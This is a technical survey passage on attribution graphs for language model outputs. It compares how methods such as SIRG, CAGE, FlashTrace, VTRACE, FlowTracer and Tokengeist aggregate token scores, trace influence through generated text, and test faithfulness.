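The rules also respond differently when two fragments are merged. If a sentence splitter misses the boundary between A and B, the combined fragment has a sum of 0.99, a mean of 0.04 and a maximum of 0.60. The maximum preserves A's high score but also applies it to B's text. Because merging can never lower a maximum, missed boundaries always make fragments look at least as important as before under this rule.

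Walker and Ewetz split both prompt and answer into sentences and average the whole block of token scores for each pair, without filtering out linking tokens. If every token in the target gave the scores in the table, the block means would be 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01, and B would rank first. Scaled to add up to 1, these means give A 40% of the weight, B 50% and C 10%. Scaling the maxima instead would give A 91%. The same token matrix can therefore produce quite different graphs. Their perturbation method avoids the problem by replacing whole sentences and measuring the effect directly.

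The loss from averaging is easiest to see when only one position contains the signal. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on pairs of texts that differ only in their final token. Averaging over all positions gave almost exactly the final-token difference divided by the length of the text. Over 5,030 pairs, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99999. The paper measured differences in activity rather than attribution scores, but averaging shrinks a single high attribution score in the same way.

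On the target side, one comparison favours a rule between the mean and the maximum. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* credits a document when it contributes strongly to a set percentage of a statement's tokens. Replacing this rule with the maximum over the statement's tokens lowered results by 0.69% to 19.16%. The paper also tested a plain average, and reports that results declined overall without its own rule. The comparison therefore doesn't support SIRG's averaging over target words, and it doesn't test the maximum over source tokens. Hu and colleagues don't compare the maximum with other rules in their experiments.

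### Long fragments win by chance

The maximum avoids dilution but is biased toward longer fragments, which have more tokens and so more chances of a high score. Suppose all the scores are random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The highest of 5 scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of 50 is about 2.25. A 50-token fragment would get a higher score than a 5-token fragment 10 times out of 11, even though both are irrelevant.

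Averaging over the target's content words reduces the noise, but it may reduce the signal even more. Suppose the target has nine content words and each score has a noise level of 0.1. Averaging lowers the noise level to 0.033, but if only one of the nine words draws on the true source, it also lowers the source's score from 0.60 to 0.067. An irrelevant fragment of 50 tokens has an expected maximum of 0.075 from noise alone, so it would rank about level with a short fragment that contains the true source. If all nine words drew on the same source token, its average would still be 0.60 and the noise would hardly matter.

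In SIRG, the bias may favour the model's own output. SIRG splits the answer only at line breaks, so an earlier paragraph of the answer can be several times as long as a passage sentence, which gives it a better chance of becoming a source for later fragments. Hu and colleagues associate strong dependence on earlier output with hallucination, and part of that association could come from fragment length. The problem is smaller for answers that are short lists, where most lines are single sentences.

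There are several ways to correct for length, each with its own weakness:

- **Subtract the maximum expected from noise.** With a noise level of 0.1, a 50-token fragment with a maximum of 0.30 drops to about 0.08, and a 5-token fragment with 0.25 drops to about 0.13. The order reverses. This requires an estimate of the noise, and the expected values assume that errors are normal and independent.
- **Average the few highest scores.** One stray peak then has less effect, but longer fragments still have more scores to choose from.
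- **Divide the sum by the square root of the length.** Random noise then has the same spread at every length, but a constant background still grows. A version of C with 400 tokens would score 0.20 and overtake A.
- **Shuffle the scores.** We can randomly reassign all the token scores many times and count how often a fragment of the same length gets as high a maximum. In the example, a random set of 20 tokens would include the highest-scoring of the 124 tokens 16% of the time. A would therefore not stand out, because the test ignores how far 0.60 is above the other scores.

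Cutting the sources into windows of equal length would remove the bias without the need to estimate the noise. But it would also split sentences and claims, which would defeat the purpose of a graph of meaningful fragments.

### Choosing the edges

A graph that kept every nonzero entry of *W* would link each answer fragment to almost everything before it. Hu and colleagues describe two ways to select edges. The top-*k* rule keeps the *k* highest-scoring sources for each target. The adaptive rule sorts the scores from highest to lowest and cuts the list at the largest drop:

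$$m = \arg\max_{i}\,(v_i - v_{i+1})$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the score in position *i* of the sorted list, and the rule keeps the first *m* sources. Suppose five sources score 0.60, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.05. The drops between them are 0.38, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.13, so the adaptive rule keeps only the source with 0.60. Top-3 also keeps the sources with 0.22 and 0.20, but leaves out the one with 0.18 although its score is nearly as high.

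The adaptive rule is sensitive to the highest score. If that score were 0.30 instead of 0.60, the largest drop would come after 0.18, and the rule would keep four sources. The graph would have three more edges even though those three sources' scores hadn't changed. Taking the maximum within each source may make early cuts more likely, because a single high token score is enough to separate one source from the rest.

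Both rules always keep at least one edge, although showing no source might be the most informative result for a claim with no basis in the context. If every source of an invented claim scores below 0.02, top-3 still draws three edges and the adaptive rule draws at least one. Walker and Ewetz let users remove edges below a threshold, which can leave a node with no visible source. But they first scale the weights to add up to 1, so whether an edge stays depends on the source's share of the total, not the strength of its support.

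Hu and colleagues tested both rules by training a hallucination detector on the resulting graphs, using RAGTruth answers from Llama-13B. The F1 score was highest at *k* = 15 and lower at 20. The table gives recall, here the share of sound answers that the detector accepts.

| Edges kept for each target | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of sound answers | 84.8% | 87.6% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 85.5% |

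The adaptive rule tended to keep only one or two sources, which explains why its recall is close to that of *k* = 1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the rule gave the detector too little information. They suggest that with too many edges, the detector may wrongly flag a conflict between the target and an unimportant source as a hallucination.

The differences are small. All six percentages are consistent with a test set with 145 sound answers. If so, *k* = 15 accepts one more of them than *k* = 10 and ten more than *k* = 1. The recall in SIRG's main results for Llama-13B is 85.5%, the same as the adaptive rule's, so those results probably don't use the best setting found here.

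The comparison also doesn't show that 15 edges give the most faithful graph. The detector reads the text of the selected sources, so extra edges can help it by giving it more text to check the answer against. In Hu and colleagues' example about sesame seeds, the three passages contain about 20 sentences. Fifteen edges could cover three-quarters of them, so the graph might exclude little of the text. Fewer edges may be more useful to someone who wants to see what a sentence depended on, even if the detector performs worse with them.

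Repeated text also uses up edges. In the sesame passages, three sentences about toasting the seeds and one about adding them to side dishes each appear twice. Both copies of a sentence can be among the top *k*, and the graph then shows fewer distinct sources than its number of edges suggests.

### What normalising a row hides

Edge weights are easier to read on a common scale. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its total, so that the weights of the edges into a fragment add up to 1. Hu and colleagues also normalise the weights, with an upper bound of 1, but don't specify the calculation.

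Consider two answer fragments with three possible sources each:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly supported fragment, raw scores | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weakly supported fragment, raw scores | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Either fragment, after dividing by the row total | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

After normalisation, a fragment with weak support everywhere looks as well supported as one with ten times the support. Dividing by the highest score in the row has the same effect. Dividing by the highest score in the whole table preserves the difference, but it also preserves differences in scale that come from the logits rather than from support.

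Normalising a row doesn't change which edges SIRG selects, because dividing all the row's scores by the same positive number preserves their order and the position of the largest drop. It also shouldn't affect SIRG's detector, which receives the text of the fragments without the edge weights. The loss affects people who read the weights as degrees of support.

Removing the target's scores for its own words also loses information. Suppose a passage supplies 20% of one fragment's score and 80% of another's, and the rest comes from earlier words in each fragment itself. SIRG sets the scores within each fragment to zero. If it then divides by the row total, both fragments have a single edge with a weight of 1.

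This matters for SIRG's own theory, in which hallucinated words resemble linking tokens and depend mainly on earlier words in the same sentence. The graph can show only a related property, dependence on earlier lines of the answer. Each node could display the share of attribution that falls within its own fragment, which would restore this information, and the raw total, which would distinguish strong support from weak.

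Walker and Ewetz normalise because they trace influence through earlier generated text by multiplying edge weights, and weights above 1 can make the products explode. In one of their examples, the only text with visible influence after they removed the normalisation was a generated sentence outside the target. They also measured the effect with the deletion test on 100 MorehopQA questions. The table gives RISE, where lower is better. "Attention × IG" multiplies attention weights by integrated-gradients scores.

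| Model and base attribution method | Rows add up to 1 | Negative scores set to zero only | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × IG | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Qwen 3 14B, perturbation | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |

Normalising the rows clearly helps with perturbation scores. With attention × IG it makes little difference, and the 8B model did slightly better without it, although Walker and Ewetz describe the benefit as consistent. These results concern the ranking of prompt sentences after tracing, so they don't show that normalised weights accurately measure how well a source supports a fragment. A graph can use normalised weights for tracing and still display the raw totals.

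### The sesame-milk graph

The sesame-milk hallucination is the fourth item in the answer that lists ten uses for sesame seeds. It gives a recipe of powdered seeds and water, and cites passage 2.

To find the sources of this line, SIRG averages the attribution vectors of the content items in it, such as "sesame milk", "fine powder" and "water". It then scores every sentence in the prompt and the four earlier lines of the answer (an introduction and the first three uses). The six later uses get a score of zero. In the resulting graph, the line depends mainly on passage 1, passage 3 and the model's earlier output.

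The passages help explain these links. Passage 1 mentions homemade sesame milk, passage 3 describes the seeds and a paste made from them, and passage 2 covers only toasting. Hu and colleagues conclude that the citation of passage 2 is wrong and that the line is probably a hallucination.

The graph does show the wrong citation. But the annotators objected to the recipe, and the edge to passage 1 can't show that the recipe is missing from the passages. If two of eight content items each give 0.60 to the word "milk" in passage 1 and the other six give it nothing, the edge scores 0.15. A reader can't tell from that score that the words about milk had a source and the words about grinding did not.

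Other lines in the same answer show why a mismatch between citation and graph is an unreliable sign of hallucination. The seventh use is a tahini salad dressing, again cited to passage 2. Passage 1 mentions this dressing and passage 3 explains that tahini is a sesame paste, so a faithful graph would probably disagree with the citation even though the content is supported. The eighth use is adding the seeds to breads and muffins, cited to passage 1. No passage mentions baked goods, but passage 1 recommends adding the seeds to side dishes, so a graph could well link the line to passage 1 and appear to confirm the citation.

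The edges from earlier output are also hard to interpret. The ten lines of the list have a similar form, most mention sesame seeds, and each ends with a citation. "Passage" is a noun, so it can pass the content filter even though the model may have produced it largely by following the pattern of the previous lines. A link to earlier output could therefore reflect the format of the list instead of the source of the recipe.

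Position adds to the problem because later lines have more earlier output as possible sources. The fourth use has four earlier answer lines and about 20 passage sentences to draw on. If all fragments were equally long and their scores were random, about 17% of its highest-scoring sources would come from earlier output. For the tenth use, with ten earlier lines, the figure would be about 33%. The fifth use, roasting the seeds as a topping for salads, would be a better comparison for the sesame-milk line, because passage 1 supports it and its position and format are nearly the same. If the sesame-milk line depended much more on earlier output than the fifth use did, position and format could not easily explain the difference.

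## Influence that passes through earlier generated text

When a model works something out in one sentence and uses the result in the next, part of the prompt's influence on the second sentence passes through the first. Suppose the prompt contains a passage that names a film's director. The model writes "Ortega directed the film, which runs 112 minutes" and then starts the next sentence with "She". The passage influences "She" mainly by leading the model to write "Ortega".

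Summing the direct scores of the second sentence misses this influence because the sum covers only the context block of the attribution matrix. The links to earlier output are in the triangular block. This loss is separate from dilution and would occur even with perfect token scores. SIRG keeps links between answer fragments but doesn't follow them over several steps.

### Adding up every path

Take a prompt with two tokens, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and an answer with two tokens, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>. Each row shows how much a generated token draws on earlier tokens, with invented scores:

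| Generated token | *p*<sub>1</sub> | *p*<sub>2</sub> | *g*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*<sub>1</sub> | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| *g*<sub>2</sub> | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

*p*<sub>2</sub> has a stronger direct link to *g*<sub>2</sub> (0.2) than *p*<sub>1</sub> does (0.1). But 0.7 of *g*<sub>2</sub>'s score goes to *g*<sub>1</sub>, whose own score is split between *p*<sub>1</sub> (0.9) and *p*<sub>2</sub> (0.1). Multiplying the weights along each indirect path and adding the direct link gives a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 for *p*<sub>1</sub> and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 for *p*<sub>2</sub>, so *p*<sub>1</sub> has more influence on *g*<sub>2</sub> overall.

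A direct sum over both answer tokens would also put *p*<sub>1</sub> first, by 1.0 to 0.3, because it includes *g*<sub>1</sub>'s row. The loss is therefore most serious when we explain only part of an answer, such as the last line of a calculation.

Walker and Ewetz do this calculation for all tokens at once in their method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE). It starts from the attribution matrix *T*, sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total:

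$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},0)}$$

It then adds up the paths of every length:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *A* has extra rows of zeros for the prompt tokens to make it square. *A* contains the direct links, *A*² adds up all two-step paths, and so on. The series ends because no token can depend on a later one. To explain a span of the answer, CAGE adds up the span's rows of *Y* and reports the prompt columns.

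The paper also gives a formula for a single row, which, read literally, covers only direct links and two-step paths. If *p* leads to *g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>2</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> to *g*<sub>3</sub>, each with a weight of 1, the single-row formula gives *p* a score of 0 for *g*<sub>3</sub>, while the matrix formula gives it a score of 1.

We can also read *Y* as the result of a random walk. The walk starts at the target token and repeatedly steps back to one of the current token's sources, with probability equal to the edge weight, until it reaches the prompt. A prompt token's score is the probability that the walk ends there. For example, 73% of walks from *g*<sub>2</sub> end at *p*<sub>1</sub>.

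Every walk ends in the prompt, so a generated token's prompt scores always add up to 1. CAGE therefore can't show that a statement came from what the model learned in training. Suppose half of *g*<sub>1</sub>'s content came from training, and we gave that half a separate "no source" column. The scores for *g*<sub>2</sub> would then be 0.415 for *p*<sub>1</sub> and 0.235 for *p*<sub>2</sub>, with 0.35 left unexplained. CAGE has no such column, although a reader would most want to see the unexplained share when the context doesn't support a claim.

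Multiplying the weights also assumes that influence passes through each step in a fixed proportion. A path weight of 0.63 doesn't predict what would happen without *p*<sub>1</sub>, because the model might then still write *g*<sub>1</sub> or write a different token in its place. Walker and Ewetz accept this limit and describe CAGE as a "structured abstraction" for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

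### What CAGE improves

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct sums for five base attribution methods and four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using three datasets:

- **Facts** gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for three of them. The answer is fixed in advance, and the task is to explain two of its three claims.
- **Math** consists of word problems with at least three sentences, mixed with distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." The task is to explain the final sentence of the model's solution.
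- **MorehopQA** contains questions that require several steps of reasoning over long passages.

On Math, they measured attribution coverage, the share of a problem's *n* real sentences that each get between half and one and a half times 1/*n* of the total score. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%, and its three losses were smaller than 0.01. For perturbation scores with Qwen 3 4B, coverage rose from 0.191 to 0.442.

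Coverage is a weak test, however, because a method can do well by spreading its scores evenly. If a problem has four real sentences and four distractors, a method that scores all eight equally gives each one-eighth of the total. This meets the threshold of half of 1/4, so coverage is perfect even though the method hasn't distinguished the real sentences from the distractors. Tracing paths mixes several rows and can make scores more even, which may account for part of CAGE's gain.

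The deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE beat direct sums in all 120 comparisons across the three datasets, four models, five base methods and two measures (RISE and MAS). The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. The table gives RISE on MorehopQA, where lower is better. Like perturbation, context length probing removes sentences, but it measures the change in the model's whole predicted distribution.

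| Base attribution method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Perturbation | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

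Path tracing doesn't make up for weak token scores. With Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients with CAGE still do worse than perturbation without it.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to interpret an extra path. The prompt lists five facts, the answer repeats the second, third and fifth, and the task is to explain the last two facts in the answer. Direct sums and CAGE both find the third and fifth facts in the prompt, but CAGE also gives weight to the second. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already listed. But CAGE would draw the same path if the model had used the previous line only to copy its format, because each generated sentence passes all its weight back to its own sources.

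### Grouping tokens before tracing paths

When the base method scores tokens, Walker and Ewetz average the scores into sentence blocks before they trace paths. The film example shows that this order matters.

The sentence about Ortega is fragment *G*. In a simplified version, "Ortega" depends only on passage *a*, "112" depends only on passage *b*, and "She" depends only on "Ortega". Tracing paths between tokens gives passage *a* a score of 1 for "She" and passage *b* a score of 0. If we group the tokens into fragments first, *G* gets half its weight from *a* and half from *b*. "She" depends only on *G*, so each passage gets a score of 0.5. Passage *b* gets its share through "112", even though "She" does not depend on that token.

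The error can also reverse a ranking. If nine tokens of *G* drew on *b* and only "Ortega" drew on *a*, the fragment graph would give 0.9 to *b* and 0.1 to *a*. Removing weak edges would then eliminate *a*, the true source of "She", first.

The theory of Markov chains, which describes random walks like the one above, has a condition under which grouping is harmless. A chain is lumpable if all members of a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. For fragments *G* and *H*, this means

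$$\sum_{l \in H} A_{kl} = \sum_{l \in H} A_{k'l} \quad \text{for all tokens } k, k' \text{ in } G$$

The condition must hold for every pair of fragments, including a fragment paired with itself. "Ortega" moves to passage *a* with probability 1 and "112" with probability 0, so the example does not meet the condition.

Real text almost never meets this condition exactly. The first token of a sentence has no earlier token in it to draw on, so the other tokens would have to draw nothing from their own sentence either. The prompt scores will still be right under a looser condition, which is that all the sentence's tokens lead to the same mix of outside fragments when we follow the links inside the sentence until they leave it. A sentence that paraphrases one passage throughout might come close to this, but a sentence that combines facts from two passages usually won't.

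Even then, averaging over the source tokens can rank short sources too high, as it does for direct scores. We should sum the scores over the source tokens and average only over the target tokens.

A safer order is to trace paths between tokens first and then add up the prompt scores for each fragment. SIRG already computes the full attribution matrix, so the extra calculation would be small compared with the backward passes that produce the matrix. The result would be a total for each source, but we can also recover the intermediate steps. Let *v<sub>k</sub>* be the total influence of token *k* on the target. The influence that flows from fragment *H* through fragment *G* is then

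$$F_{H \to G} = \sum_{k \in G} v_k \sum_{l \in H} A_{kl}$$

For "She", *v* is 1 for "Ortega" and 0 for "112", so the edge from passage *a* has a flow of 1 and the edge from *b* has a flow of 0. A drawback is that each target needs its own graph, since a later sentence about the film's length would use "112" and need the edge from *b* instead.

This remedy can't be used when the base method removes whole sentences, as Walker and Ewetz's perturbation method does, because the resulting scores don't show which words of an intermediate sentence came from which source.

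### Weighted hops in FlashTrace

Token-level tracing takes a lot of computation when a model writes thousands of reasoning tokens before it answers, and direct links are also least informative in those cases. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a retrieval task and compared a direct answer with an answer after explicit reasoning. As the reasoning grew, its share of the final answer's score rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of key prompt tokens among the top 10% by score fell from 26% to below 10%. These figures come from a single example, but the pattern is plausible because an answer usually restates the last line of the reasoning.

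FlashTrace, their method, lowers the cost by adding up the vectors of the target tokens before scoring them. In an attention layer, source token *j* contributes *α<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>* to target token *i*, where *α<sub>ij</sub>* is an attention weight and *v<sub>j</sub>* is a vector that depends only on the source. The contribution to a whole span *S* is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

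FlashTrace is fast because only the attention weights, which are single numbers, have to be added up over the whole span.

FlashTrace then follows the reasoning backwards in hops:

1. Explain the final answer, which gives a score to every earlier token.
2. Use the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights, add up those tokens' vectors with these weights, and explain the result.
3. Multiply the new prompt scores by the share of the first hop's score that fell on the reasoning, and add them to the first hop's prompt scores.

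More hops continue in the same way. If **w**<sup>(*k*)</sup> contains the prompt scores from hop *k* and *ρ<sub>k</sub>* is the share that fell on the reasoning, the result is

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{w}^{(0)} + \rho_0\,\mathbf{w}^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\,\mathbf{w}^{(2)} + \dots$$

In the four-token example, the first hop gives *p*<sub>1</sub> a score of 0.1 and *g*<sub>1</sub> a score of 0.7. The second hop gives *p*<sub>1</sub> a score of 0.9, so the total is again 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73.

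The weights also prevent the grouping error in FlashTrace. Although the method treats all the reasoning as one span, "Ortega" would enter the second hop with a weight of 1 and "112" with a weight of 0, so passage *b* would get no credit. Pan and colleagues use one recursive hop in their main experiments, so any score still on the reasoning after that hop never reaches the prompt.

FlashTrace's speed advantage depends on the length of the target. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method, information flow routes (IFR), took more than 38 minutes. IFR scores information flow in a similar way but explains one token at a time. On HotpotQA questions with 4,096-token contexts, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7 seconds.

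FlashTrace also had better RISE scores than IFR on HotpotQA (0.033 against 0.074), on MorehopQA (0.128 against 0.146) and, by a small margin, on MATH (0.348 against 0.354). But an ablation on MorehopQA casts doubt on the role of recursion:

| Recursive hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

Lower is better for both RISE and MAS. Pan and colleagues write that one hop significantly improves faithfulness, but it makes RISE slightly worse and MAS only slightly better. FlashTrace's advantage over IFR on this dataset must therefore come mainly from how it combines the target tokens.

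They also compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. That version scored 0.116 on RISE and took 11.2 seconds per example. FlashTrace, which treats the reasoning as one span, scored 0.128 and took 0.72 seconds. It takes 94% less time, but its RISE score is about 10% worse.

Results on variable tracking suggest why deletion tests may undervalue recursion. In this task, the model has to follow a chain of assignments, such as *X*<sub>2</sub> = *X*<sub>1</sub>, hidden among irrelevant text. With four steps, FlashTrace's top 10% of tokens included 76% of the relevant text, compared with 25% for IFR. Yet FlashTrace scored slightly worse on RISE, a deletion test, at 0.110 against 0.102. If removing one assignment breaks the chain, a method that finds only that assignment can do as well on the deletion test as one that finds them all.

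Pan and colleagues describe two ways FlashTrace can fail. When many tokens each contribute a little to an answer, it spreads the score thinly and can miss important evidence. It can also give formatting and connective tokens more score than their meaning justifies, an effect that resembles the constant background in summed scores.

### Many weak paths in VTRACE

FlashTrace follows a limited number of hops. VTRACE, Yuan and colleagues' method for models that take images and text, instead adds up all paths, as CAGE does. In one of their examples, the decisive evidence is an officer's cap in a picture, which the model's reasoning mentions only indirectly, through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 image patches, the cap ranks 164th by direct links, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd by the sum of all paths. No single path carries much of the cap's influence, so keeping only the strongest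 edges would hide it.

VTRACE divides all direct scores by the largest one in the matrix, which gives *Ŵ*, and multiplies by a factor γ for each step:

$$R = \gamma\widehat{W} + \gamma^2\widehat{W}^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma\widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

Unlike the rows in CAGE, these weights need not add up to 1, so a score can grow with the number of paths. Suppose 50 tokens lie between a source and a target, and every link has a weight of 0.1 after multiplying by γ. The direct link contributes 0.1, but all paths together contribute 0.1 × 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 11.7. Weak links that carry information can add up this way, but so can a small constant background. The choice of γ therefore matters more for long responses.

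VTRACE computes a token's final score by multiplying its outgoing influence on the target by 1 plus the influence it receives from earlier tokens, so the score isn't a pure path total either. If two prompt tokens each have an outgoing influence of 0.5, and earlier tokens contribute 0 to the first and 2 to the second, their scores are 0.5 and 1.5. This favours tokens that collect information from other tokens, and later tokens have more opportunities to do so.

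In an ablation by Yuan and colleagues, removing the multi-hop step worsened the results more than removing any other component. When they ranked image and text tokens together, removing this step worsened the area under the deletion curve from 0.187 to 0.273. Removing either the correction for shared content or the scaling between image and text worsened it only to 0.200. When they ranked image tokens alone, removing the multi-hop step worsened the area less, from 0.327 to 0.362.

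In the FlashTrace ablation, by contrast, recursion barely changed the deletion score. The two experiments use different models, tasks and base scores, so they don't establish how much path tracing helps in general, but they do show that crediting a method's overall advantage to its path tracing requires an ablation.

### Paths through punctuation

SIRG's word filter ignores most linking tokens in the fragment it explains. If we applied the same filter to the intermediate steps of a path, we might cut important routes. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* that the tokens that pass on the most information are often punctuation marks and line breaks.

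Their method, FlowTracer, builds a graph from attention weights. It first finds how much influence each token *i* has on the answer through all paths, a quantity *h*(*i*). It then rescales the weight *W<sub>ik</sub>* of each link from token *i* to a later token *k*:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

FlowTracer sets links to tokens that never affect the answer to zero and makes the remaining links out of each token add up to 1, whereas CAGE makes the links into each token add up to 1. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question through its graph and records how much passes through each token on the way to the answer.

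Dong and colleagues applied this to solutions that Qwen3-4B-Base wrote for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The tokens with the highest flow were typically punctuation, line breaks, mathematical operators and repeated variable names. Nouns and verbs tended to have low flow. The researchers then masked the attention to 20% of the tokens and let the model generate the rest again:

| Tokens masked | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
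|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest-flow 20% | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| Highest-flow 20% | 45.9% | 14.9% |

The experiment shows that the high-flow tokens matter to the answer, but not that they matter because they carry facts from the question. Masking so much punctuation might disrupt the model in other ways. It would also help to know whether masking tokens chosen only for their high attention, without tracing flow, has the same effect.

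The findings are still a reason to apply a content filter only at the end of the path being explained. Suppose 0.7 of a target content word's score comes from a comma, and 0.9 of the comma's score comes from a passage. The path from the passage through the comma then contributes 0.63 of the word's score. A filter that removed the comma as an intermediate token would remove that whole contribution, even though both ends of the path are meaningful text.

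### Tracing a claim through a conversation

In a conversation with an AI agent, the original source of a claim may be many turns back. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Direct attribution gives its highest score to the preceding message, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The claim goes back to an earlier decision that the customer was eligible. That decision combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record, which the assistant had found using the customer's ID.

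Tokengeist finds such sources by repeating attribution one turn at a time. It scores the sentences before the claim, gives each earlier turn the highest score of any of its sentences, and selects up to three turns. It then explains each selected turn that the assistant wrote in the same way, and ends the branch at any turn the user wrote. A result from an external tool has no generated tokens to explain, so Tokengeist links it to the assistant turn that called the tool.

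On TauBench, a set of simulated airline and retail conversations, direct attribution found an average of 18% of the original sources and Tokengeist found 87%, across four models and two attention-based scoring methods. Some of this gain follows from how the measure is defined, because direct attribution stops after at most three turns, whereas the graphs that Tokengeist traces contain about 18 turns on average. But the F1 score for links, which penalises wrong links, also improved. With averaged attention from Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 20.6% to 55.0%.

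Recursion raised source recall on TauBench by 33 to 71 percentage points. The fixed links from tool results to tool calls don't explain this increase, because without recursion they added at most 4 points.

However, source recall doesn't measure faithfulness to the model. Tang and colleagues also tried scoring by text similarity alone, and recursion raised that method's source recall from 39.8% to 76.5%. Tokengeist can therefore recover much of a claim's history without information about how the model produced it. In the main TauBench test, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns, but other models supplied the attention scores. Language models produced the reference graphs, with human checks.

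The gain also appears when the same model writes the replies and serves as the reader. In a smaller test of this setup with Llama-3.1-8B, source recall rose from 31.3% to 89.3%.

Tokengeist can also make the grouping error. Its first step explains only the selected claim, but each later step explains a whole assistant turn. If the assistant decided on the refund and confirmed the customer's seat in the same turn, the trace could continue to the source of the seat number, although the refund claim doesn't depend on it. Such extra sources don't lower source recall, the headline figure. Tang and colleagues leave span-level tracing to future work, partly because it would make the graphs larger and their weights harder to compare.

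### The cost of removing negative scores

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE all replace negative contributions with zero. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative weights would make path totals unstable, because signs would flip from one step to the next and paths would cancel. As with SIRG's maximum, the resulting graph can't show when the context made the model's output less likely.

Suppose a passage says that a museum closed in 2019, and the model writes that the museum is open. The passage may have made that sentence less likely, which would give it a negative score. Compare this case with one in which the passage had no effect:

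| Raw scores for the sentence | Source 1 | Passage about the closure | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage opposed the sentence | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| The passage had no effect | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Either case, after clipping and scaling | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two cases become identical. This is a serious loss for faithfulness hallucinations, because someone checking the answer needs to find passages that conflict with it. The same loss affects longer paths. If a later sentence relies on the claim that the museum is open, the graph won't show that the passage opposed that claim.

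The normalisation test described earlier doesn't show that clipping is necessary. With perturbation scores, clipping alone barely changed RISE, and the large improvement came only when Walker and Ewetz also scaled the rows to sum to 1. They didn't test rows that were scaled but kept their signs.

Such a test would be easy to set up. Dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values would turn the museum scores into 0.46, −0.38 and 0.15. No path weight could then exceed 1 in size, and the path totals could not grow without limit. Supporting and opposing paths could still cancel unless we added them up separately. DeltaTrace keeps signs when it divides the effect of the context on a fixed response. Walker and Ewetz name signed graphs as a direction for future work.

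## Tests of whether the graph tracks the model's computation

No base attribution method, word filter or edge rule guarantees a faithful graph. To find out whether a graph reflects the model's computation, we have to change the text and measure how the model responds.

### The perturbation test in the SIRG paper

Hu and colleagues ran such a test on 100 RAGTruth samples with Llama-7B. They ranked the source fragments by their relevance to a target fragment, then changed the model's input in ten steps. The "generation" version started with no fragments and added them from most to least relevant, while the "pruning" version started with the full text and masked fragments from least to most relevant. At each step they measured the squared difference between the model's final embedding and the one for the full text, and how strongly the model predicted the target fragment. They also added and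 masked fragments in random order for comparison.

Adding the top-ranked fragment changed both measures the most. Masking had a large effect for high-ranked fragments and little effect for low-ranked ones. The curves changed more gradually when the order was random, so SIRG ranks sources better than chance.

The size of the difference is harder to judge because the paper plots the curves but doesn't report the areas under them. For a quantitative comparison, it refers readers to Bakish and colleagues, whose results cover token scores on other tasks rather than SIRG's fragments.

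Beating chance is also weak evidence that SIRG's grouping helps, because SIRG starts from AttnLRP scores, which had already beaten a random order by a wide margin in Achtibat and colleagues' tests on single tokens. Many ways of combining those scores would probably beat chance too, including the plain averaging that SIRG is meant to improve on. Showing that the grouping makes the result more faithful would require running the same test on several graphs built from the same attribution matrix, with and without the word filter, and with the maximum or the average over source tokens. Hu and colleagues report no such comparison and leave the evaluation of different attribution methods at the fragment level to future work.

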